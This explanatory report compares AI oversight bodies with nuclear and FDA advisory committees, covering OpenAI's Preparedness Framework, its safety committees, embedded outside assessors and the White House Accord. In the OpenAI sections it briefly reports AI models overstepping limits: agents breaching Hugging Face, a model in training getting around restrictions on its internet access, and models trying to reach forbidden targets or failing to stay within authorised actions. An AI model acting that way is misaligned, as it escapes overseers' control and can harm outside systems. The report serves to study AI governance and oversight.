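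She borrows much less from the board's powers. Her board would decide whether the project could train a larger model or use a new one for certain research. At each major stage, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe. They could continue only if her board approved by a supermajority. She thinks the closest comparison for these powers may be the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose decisions are binding.

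Hastings-Woodhouse wants members of the AI board to have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. The board that oversees the Energy Department's nuclear sites already had a broad legal right of access, but the department recently denied its requests anyway. This supports giving the AI board binding powers, because officials would find it much harder to withhold documents from a board whose approval they needed for their next training run.

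Binding powers could also encourage the President to fill empty seats, but only if the law treated a missing vote as a no. Suppose the board had five members and needed four votes to approve a new model. Two vacancies would block approval, so the President would have a strong reason to fill them, and just as strong a reason to choose people who would vote yes. Congress might also suspend the rule if it thought China was about to get ahead. Staggered terms and protection from dismissal would help, though probably not against a President and Congress who both wanted to bypass the board.

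A board with these powers would decide which models to approve and be answerable for them, and it would need its own advisers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has thousands of staff as well as the reactor safety committee, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separate teams for auditing and for estimating risk. These teams would work inside the project, so there would still be a good case for an outside committee that published what it could.

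She wants to confine the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, but admits that there is no clear line between the two. If a rival country is close to building AGI, members may accept a risk they would otherwise have refused, perhaps without realising it. Under the Energy Department's law, the Secretary can decline to carry out a safety measure that would interfere with the supply of weapons, but must tell the President and Congress. A similar rule for an AGI project could let the President overrule the board for strategic reasons if the President signed the decision and reported it to Congress. The board could then give its honest opinion of the safety case, and everyone would know who had decided to take the risk. However, a President in a hurry might use the power every time.

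Choosing the members could be the hardest part to copy. Nuclear safety has a recognised profession with decades of operating experience, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates for the Energy Department's board. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that AI has no settled equivalent. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and recommends choosing people who understand those risks. In the same survey, though, people who knew these ideas were also much more likely to be worried, so her test would tend to select members who already thought the project dangerous. Those members might be right, but the project's supporters would say the board was biased against them, and limiting the number of members from one party would not address that objection.

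## Medicines advisory committees: public votes, conflicts of interest and overruled advice

The FDA's drug committees vote in public on specific questions, so anyone can check whether the agency followed their advice. Researchers have done this for hundreds of meetings. Outsiders can't do the same for a British nuclear company's safety committee, because its minutes aren't published.

The FDA also has more control over its advisers than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over the reactor committee. It chooses which drugs they review and writes the questions they vote on. For nine months in 2025 and 2026, it gave them no drugs to review.

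### From application to vote

FDA staff review the trial results for every new drug but refer few to a committee. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* explains that they mainly do so for important new types of medicine or for awkward cases, such as a drug that patients badly want but that may do little. The share of approved drugs on which the FDA had consulted a committee fell from 55 percent in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*.

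Each committee covers a field such as cancer or neurology. Most members are medical or scientific experts, and others represent patients, consumers or industry. Permanent members generally serve for several years, while temporary ones join for a particular meeting because they know the subject. Little is known about how temporary members affect decisions, as Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*.

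The company and the FDA usually write separate briefing papers. At the meeting, both present their case, committee members question them, and the public can often speak. The committee then votes, and the FDA publishes the result in the minutes. Afterwards, FDA officials decide whether to approve the drug.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. At 219 of them, members voted on whether to approve a new drug, and they favoured approval 149 times. Other votes concerned new uses for existing drugs, safety warnings and withdrawals. By November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 (88 percent) of the 298 votes that could be compared with a decision.

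For new drugs, the split between favourable and unfavourable votes depends heavily on when the counting stops.

| Counted | FDA approved after a favourable vote | FDA did not approve after an unfavourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| In November 2022, leaving out votes that a later vote replaced | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The bottom row shows that the FDA approved a third of the drugs that received unfavourable votes. The median wait for these approvals was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a favourable vote, so in many cases the companies may have produced better evidence after the vote. The FDA rarely took that evidence back to its advisers, and held a second vote on only eight drugs in the twelve years.

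For the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, advisory committee members voted to wait for trial results, but the FDA approved both before the results arrived.

Daval and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of votes from 2008 to 2015, which found that the FDA went against its advisers 22 percent of the time and was usually stricter than they were when they disagreed. The earlier researchers stopped counting after one year, which explains the apparent contradiction with the 97 and 67 percent figures. At one year, Daval's figures also make the FDA look stricter, with 22 drugs still unapproved after favourable votes and only 8 approved after unfavourable ones. The FDA later approved most of those 22 drugs.

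The most recent count covers far fewer votes. The investment bank Jefferies found that the FDA went against three of seven advisory committee ("adcomm") votes in 2025, compared with 16 percent between 2020 and 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. If the true rate were still 16 percent, three or more disagreements in seven votes would happen by chance about 9 percent of the time, so the 2025 figure is only weak evidence that the FDA has become more likely to go against its committees.

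### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

An agreement rate of 88 percent could mean that the advisers persuade the FDA, or that they read the same data and reach the conclusion the FDA had already reached. Daval and colleagues raise a third possibility, that the FDA organises meetings to favour the decision it wants.

Two votes in July 2026 show how hard it is to tell. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that a committee voted 9–3 against Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and 10–3 in favour of Replimune's melanoma drug the next day. The FDA rejected the first and approved the second, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*, so both decisions count as agreement with the committee.

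But the FDA had already rejected Capricor's therapy once, and had written in its briefing papers that it missed its main goals in the trial, so the agency probably needed little persuading. The vote on Replimune's drug is more likely to have influenced the FDA, which had rejected that drug twice before. However, the officials in charge had changed since the second rejection, and the new ones might have approved it anyway.

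To measure influence, a researcher would need to know what FDA staff intended before each meeting and count how often a vote changed their minds. The published rates at which the FDA followed committee advice also leave out every drug it never sent to a committee, so an agency could achieve a high rate by avoiding meetings where it expected the committee to disagree.

### Aducanumab: the question and the vote

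Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, reduces plaques of the protein amyloid in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped its two large trials, Study 301 and Study 302, after an independent analysis found that they were unlikely to succeed. Biogen then reanalysed the data. Study 301 had still failed, but Biogen argued that patients in Study 302 had benefited.

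The FDA put the application to its neurology committee on November 6, 2020. The FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) included three voting questions on whether the trials showed that the drug worked. The results below come from Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee’s Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2020) and a later FDA letter to the committee's chair.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
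|---|---|---|---|
| Is Study 302 strong evidence, "viewed independently and without regard for Study 301"? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a third trial, Study 103, provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| In light of all the analyses, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In its first question, the FDA asked members to ignore the failed trial. *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) reports that the committee objected to the framing of the questions as well as to the drug. Some members also struggled to tell the FDA's opinion from Biogen's, because the two had written a joint briefing paper.

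Members voted separately on whether Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected the biology of the disease, but nobody asked them whether such an effect was likely to help patients. BioSpace's *Aducanumab Saga Continues as FDA Committee Members Resign Over Approval* quotes Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, as telling the meeting, "We're not using the amyloid as a surrogate". A surrogate is a measurement, such as the amount of amyloid plaque, that stands in for a benefit patients would notice.

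### Approval on a different basis

On June 7, 2021, the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval, using amyloid as the surrogate. This type of approval is available for serious diseases when a drug's effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in another trial, which the FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to finish.

The FDA switched to accelerated approval late, after spending nine months considering ordinary approval, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022). On April 7 an internal council gave unfavourable feedback on ordinary approval. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval instead, and it never asked the advisory committee about that option.

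Dunn (2021) explained the decision to the committee's chair in a letter on the day of the approval, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*. He acknowledged that the meeting had not directly discussed accelerated approval, and said the FDA had turned to that route after considering the uncertainty the members had discussed. The advice may therefore have helped to stop an ordinary approval, although in a simple count the case would appear only as an FDA approval after an unfavourable vote.

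Few advisory committees get a letter like this. But on the central question of whether removing plaque was likely to help patients, Dunn wrote only that the FDA had "concluded" that it was. A duty to respond would have changed little, since the FDA did respond. It would have been more useful to require the agency to go back to the committee when the basis for a decision changes.

Three members resigned within weeks. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Kesselheim co-authored the Daval study, though the votes and approvals it covers are public, so other researchers can check them.

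### The inquiries

The FDA completed a review of its own dealings with Biogen on May 30, a week before the approval. The reviewers thought the contacts before Biogen filed its application were appropriate, but the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects". They also concluded that a joint briefing paper was the wrong choice when FDA offices disagreed about the drug. Experts in the agency's biostatistics office had raised concerns about inconsistent trial results.

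Staff of the two House committees spent 18 months on a wider investigation and reviewed more than 500,000 pages. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a year, but the FDA couldn't give a full total because it lacked a clear record. In October 2020 FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had drafted into Biogen's section of the briefing paper, so advisory committee members read some of the FDA's wording as part of the company's case.

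The House committees recommended better records of these contacts and a protocol for joint briefing papers. The FDA's reviewers had made much the same recommendations in May 2021, and the agency was still working on them in August 2022.

Despite the FDA's approval, several large medical centres, some insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer or cover the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen earned only $3 million from the drug in 2021 and abandoned it in 2024. The public vote gave anyone who doubted the approval a clear expert opinion to cite, but it wasn't the only reason the drug failed, because the trial results were also available and the drug cost $56,000 a year at first.

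### A vote or a letter?

The reactor committee edits a consensus letter and attaches any member's dissent, whereas an FDA committee's main output is a vote count. A vote of ten to none is easy to understand, and editing cannot soften it. A vote count also shows immediately when members are split, which careful wording in a consensus letter may hide.

But a vote covers only the question the FDA asks. If the neurology committee had written its own letter about aducanumab, it could have given its opinion of amyloid as a surrogate endpoint without waiting to be asked. Members discuss their reasons before voting, and the minutes summarise them, but headlines and agreement statistics are based on the vote count.

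A small change in a question's wording can also change what the vote means. In *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*, McKenzie describes a meeting on April 30, 2026, about AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant. The FDA asked whether the drug had shown a clinically meaningful benefit, and the members voted 6–3 against. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended without a vote, thought they had become "really fixated" on whether patients lived longer. The company had not designed the trial to answer that question. The result alone doesn't show whether the six members thought the drug was no good or wanted a different trial.

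The Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committees for the 21st Century Recommendations Toolkit* recommends a vote at every meeting that reviews a medical product, and an end to sequential voting. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, once suggested that committees might do better to discuss products without voting on them. Keeping the vote seems wiser, because without it the FDA could more easily describe a hostile discussion as mixed. But members should be able to add a question of their own and to explain in writing what would change their minds.

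### Experts with ties to the companies

Federal ethics law bars many members from taking part in matters in which they, their spouse or their employer has a financial interest. The agency can waive the bar if it decides that its need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict, but it must disclose the waiver before the meeting.

Waivers exist because the people who know a disease best have often worked with the companies trying to treat it. David Hunter, the ophthalmologist-in-chief at Boston Children's Hospital, for example, advises Sydnexis on its eye drops for short-sighted children. The FDA rejected the drops in 2025 and later decided to hold a committee meeting on them. Hunter told BioSpace that the trial supported approval, and suspected that the FDA's reviewers had lacked specialists. He clearly knows the subject, but he should not vote on the drops because he advises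 the company.

A published waiver discloses a member's interests but doesn't show whether they affected the vote. The FDA could often avoid this problem by letting experts with conflicts present evidence and answer questions while others deliberate and vote. The reactor committee treats conflicted members in much the same way. This approach works less well if too few people without conflicts are left to judge the answers. That is also likely to happen in AI, because the developers employ many of the people who understand the largest models.

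In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, restricted drug company employees from serving on the agency's advisory committees. *The FDA's emerging aversion to advisory committees* (Fattorini, 2025) reports that he made an exception where a statute requires their membership. Makary said he wanted to restore the "impeccable integrity" of drug reviews. Kristina Capiak, a consultant at Arthur D. Little, thought the aim understandable but told BioSpace that the agency's stricter approach to industry ties may have reduced its access to specialists when it was already short of staff. A hiring freeze had stopped the FDA from recruiting temporary members who knew the particular diseases for a cancer meeting in May 2025.

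Committees were still short of standing members in 2026. Shortly before the votes on Capricor and Replimune, BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms—but to what end?* quoted a former FDA official as saying the committee had only four. Twelve people voted on Capricor's therapy, so most were probably temporary members. The FDA had until two days before the meetings to name them, which left outsiders little time to look into their interests.

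Members also need to be independent of the officials who choose them. In July 2025 Makary, who wanted to remove a safety warning from hormone replacement therapy, held a panel on the treatment outside the usual committee system. According to KFF Health News, he packed the panel with people who agreed with him. A year later another panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids), a victory for Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s agenda. Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the panel backed them despite a lack of substantive evidence that the peptides were safe or effective. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest beforehand, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

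### The FDA stops using drug panels, then starts again

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency "would like to get away" from committee meetings on individual drugs. He thought the meetings were redundant and took a lot of work for both the company and the FDA. He wanted committees to study questions that affect many products, such as which measurements to use in trials for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA had also begun publishing its rejection letters promptly, and Tidmarsh thought these gave the public similar insight to the meetings.

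Parts of this case are reasonable. Califf had also wanted committees to spend more time on topics that affect several drugs, according to Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committees' Future*. An FDA official complained in March 2026 that too many members come to meetings unprepared, as Sutter (2026) reported in *US FDA Official Lists Adcomm Grievances, Then An ODAC Is Scheduled*.

The argument about rejection letters is much weaker. Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner, pointed out that the FDA uses a letter to explain a decision it has already made, whereas by holding a meeting it tells outsiders that "we'd love your input before we decide". The letters also cover only rejections, so there would have been none for aducanumab, which the FDA approved. Genevieve Kanter, a public policy researcher at the University of Southern California, suggested that the agency was consolidating power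 so that it would no longer have to answer to outside experts or the public.

The policy was never entirely clear. Tidmarsh partly retreated within days, and BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms* quotes the health department as saying that the FDA would decide "on a case-by-case basis". Even so, no committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and April 30, 2026. Makary, who led the FDA for most of this gap, had called it "a slap in the face to science" in 2022 when the agency approved COVID-19 boosters for children aged 12 to 15 without consulting its vaccine committee.

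Makary left in May 2026. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, wanted more committee meetings, and the FDA soon scheduled several. In September the agency began a national search for new members and described the committees as "a cornerstone" of its work (FDA, 2026).

The FDA could stop and restart these meetings without a change in the law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can't do the same with applications for new commercial reactors, at least while the 1957 requirement remains in force. On November 30, Kennedy announced that Sara Brenner would replace Diamantas (The Straits Times, *Sara Brenner to take over as acting US FDA commissioner*, 2026), so how often the FDA's committees meet now depends partly on her.

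## OpenAI's safety advisory group and board safety committee

OpenAI has one safety committee below its chief executive and another above him. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders who review a model's test results and advise on whether to release it. The Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and it oversees the chief executive's decisions. Both committees meet in private, unlike the FDA's drug committees, which vote in public. Outsiders have to judge OpenAI's committees mainly by the company's published rules and by what it chose to say during a difficult 2026.

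### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out the advisory group's rules. It covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. The harms in question are thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each kind of capability has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during development.

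| Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report |
| Advisory group | Judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests |
| OpenAI staff | Describe the planned safeguards, how well they work and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report |
| Advisory group | Recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release |
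| Chief executive, or someone he names | Decides, and accepts any remaining risk |
| Board's safety committee | Can review the decision and demand reports |
| Full board | Can reverse the decision |

Referral to the advisory group is compulsory for every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It is also compulsory for agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance, and for major changes in how people can use an existing model. The group decides whether doubtful cases must be referred, which gives it more control over its agenda than the US reactor safety committee now has.

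However, the chief executive can ignore the group's advice or decide without it. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This is reasonable, because advisers could otherwise block a release by never finishing a review, and never have to defend a recommendation against it. But a deadline would have solved that problem. Without one, the chief executive could skip the group's advice whenever it was likely to be awkward.

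OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The framework sets no quorum and doesn't require outside members. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. It must also try to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is an odd request to make of safety advisers, who should be free to recommend a disruptive remedy and let the chief executive decide whether the disruption is worth it.

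The framework is better at assigning responsibility, since it names the chief executive or his delegate as the person who accepts the remaining risk. It is weaker on the duty to respond to advice. OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, with limits on very sensitive information. The company also promises to publish its reasons for major releases, with redactions where necessary. But it doesn't have to reveal that the advisers disagreed or explain why the chief executive rejected their advice. A British nuclear company that rejected its advisers' advice would have to give its regulator the reasons.

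One clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These are serious conditions, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

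### Which rules apply now

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The 2025 version appears to have remained in force through the autumn. A September post about GPT-6 Astra still linked to it, and the company's safety news page listed no replacement among its posts from October 7 to November 9.

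The main addition is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers smaller disasters, including any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations.

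The newer document changes little about who decides. It refers readers to an appendix of the 2025 framework for details of how OpenAI approves a release. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with California's law and an Irish subsidiary responsible for the European code, but it doesn't name a responsible person at either. OpenAI's lawyers run the process of making important changes to the document, and OpenAI presents those changes to the board's safety committee "for oversight". The document doesn't require the committee's approval.

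### How the board committee changed

The advisory group dates from the first version of the framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023. The board committee followed in May 2024, shortly after the company began training its next frontier model. OpenAI named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Other members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight, according to Carrier Management (2024). The committee was to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions, after a 90-day review of OpenAI's existing practices.

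Altman was helping to advise the board on the safety of projects he ran. Having executives on the committee gave it members who knew the models well, but also made it hard for the directors to discuss whether the executives were being careless.

That September, after the 90-day review, OpenAI acted on the committee's own recommendation and made it an independent oversight committee of the board. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the committee would have authority to delay model launches. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. "Independent" here meant independent of the company's management. The members were still OpenAI directors, with a legal duty to the organisation they oversaw.

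In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made several commitments to them. The safety committee would remain part of the foundation's board. It could require safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter would sit on the foundation's board but not on the commercial company's board, though he could observe its meetings.

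Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was advising the US government on technology. He also became a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

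His appointment gave the committee a member who understands the technology and had written about his concerns before he voted on anything. It doesn't show how often he can persuade the other members.

### What the committee can stop

OpenAI's documents differ somewhat on the committee's powers. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand information, but only the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's later undertakings to the attorneys general go further and let the committee itself halt a release. The undertakings should prevail, since OpenAI made them to officials who can take it to court, but the governance framework of May 2026 still refers readers to the older, weaker description.

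If the committee blocks a model's release, the chief executive can't overrule it, but the foundation's full board might be able to. Boards generally choose the members of their own committees, so directors who wanted the model released could try to replace the members blocking it. Doing that openly would be embarrassing, and the attorneys general would probably object, but the framework has no rule for a dispute between the committee and the board.

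The committee's power over training is less clear. Its strongest power is over releases, but OpenAI's worst incident of 2026, the breach of Hugging Face, involved models that were being tested. The full board can reverse "a decision" by the company's leadership, a phrase broad enough to include a decision to start a training run. But the directors would have to know about the run beforehand, and the advisory group normally reviews models when OpenAI plans to deploy them. Earlier review requires OpenAI to conclude that a model could pose a severe risk during development, and then to choose a point in its training for the tests.

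### The summer pause and the release of Astra

After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Many other projects involving Astra or cybersecurity had to wait until they met a tougher security standard, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

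Executives explained the pause publicly. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, as saying that teams couldn't continue until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Pachocki, who had served on the board committee in 2024, spoke as chief scientist.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

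When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task automatically.

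Under the framework, the advisory group is supposed to judge whether results like these are good enough for release. OpenAI's post says "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient but mentions neither the advisory group nor the board committee, so readers can't tell whether the advisers agreed or asked for the limits on access, or whether the directors reviewed the decision.

They also had to settle a question of compliance. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it while the update was still under way.

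OpenAI can reply that it did pause, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted the large run only after new requirements were in place, which may well satisfy the rule. But the September post describes the protections for one model, and a published standard would have let outsiders compare those protections with a requirement OpenAI had set in advance. The board committee had a particularly good reason to publish its own view at that point, because the company was writing the standard while judging the model.

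### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's account.

Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's process can stop a product, because the company acted on its own test results without a regulator forcing it to.

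The decision to stop the release is weaker evidence that either committee works. The executives may have made it themselves, the advisory group may have persuaded them, or the directors may have threatened to use their power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November post that also discusses the model, describes a process in which staff may review their determinations with the advisory group and the board committee has oversight. The post doesn't establish who made this decision, and "may" is looser than the framework's wording.

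As with the FDA and its advisers, a decision alone doesn't show who influenced it. The clearest test of the board committee would be a case in which the chief executive wanted to release a model and the committee stopped him. No such case is publicly known among the decisions in 2026. The committee could still have had influence, since executives may hold back a model if they expect the directors to object. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the advisory group's recommendation and the committee's decision with each major release, even if it had to redact the technical details.

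### Who brings them the evidence

Both committees depend on employees to do the testing and report problems. In the first version of the framework, a dedicated Preparedness team did the research and sent the advisory group regular reports. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If OpenAI has moved the work elsewhere, the advisory group can still demand the same reports, but it would need to know who is now responsible for them.

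OpenAI also dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The following week they wrote an open letter to the advisory group, the board committee and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council, because those bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they acted within the company's working norms and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the outside evaluators, when it helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

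The letter gives only their side, and a company can have good reasons for a dismissal that it can't discuss in public. But the board committee should want to know whether the complaint about fear is true, whatever it thinks of the dismissals. The framework lets any employee report a suspected violation, but this is of little use if employees think they could lose their jobs for talking about safety.

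### The embedded assessors

OpenAI has also begun to give outsiders internal access to examine its work. In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire considerably different access. The company connects these agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

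| Assessor | Known terms |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak with, and can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| METR | "Agreed access", with a narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
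| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not further defined; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Most of these terms come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), which adds that OpenAI often approves each member of the research teams. The magazine isn't neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but it bases much of its criticism on the companies' own announcements.

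Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might see what staff say about a problem. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

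In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and can ask OpenAI for a formal statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

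The critics are right that this falls short of what Altman promised. An employee doesn't need permission to hear a colleague's worries. The restriction matters most for problems nobody has written down, because assessors can request a document only if they have reason to think it exists.

It is still an improvement on the Hugging Face investigation, for which two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, found the agents' work often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A team of six with four months should be able to read far more of the evidence themselves.

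Apollo's terms for publishing are also better than its terms for access. It will write two reports, one on whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers and one on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

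*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes these terms from Apollo's announcement. They come close to obliging OpenAI to respond. The company can decline to answer, but readers will learn that it declined. The blogger welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

The assessors can't halt a release, so their work will matter most if it reaches people who can. The 2025 framework allows the advisory group to consider independent opinions as evidence but doesn't require the group to seek them. OpenAI could easily require every assessor's report to go unedited to both the advisory group and the board committee before the next major release.

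### California's lawsuit

California filed its lawsuit the same week OpenAI announced the assessors. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of "an internal culture" that puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro. Bonta was one of the two attorneys general who accepted OpenAI's undertakings about the safety committee a year earlier.

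The accusation is unproven, and the pauses and the shelved release are some evidence against it, since they delayed OpenAI and probably reduced its revenue. But most of them came after the Hugging Face incident. The committees' records would be better evidence of the company's culture than either side's public statements. If the case goes far enough for the state to demand internal documents, its lawyers can request records showing what the advisory group recommended about Astra, what the directors knew before the July breach, and whether anyone overruled them.

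## Oversight bodies at Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord

OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord calls for each company to have an independent board committee on safety but lets the company set most of the committee's rules.

OpenAI already had a board committee whose job was roughly to review its frontier models. Anthropic is better known for a trust that chooses members of its board, which is a different job from reviewing models. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have published less about who reviews their models.

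### The four layers

The Accord is only 308 words long, according to *Incumbent Advantage*, an AI Central newsletter article that attacks it. Its main provisions, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, set out four layers of "controls and audits".

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The teams running the controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment; make sure models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
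| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems |
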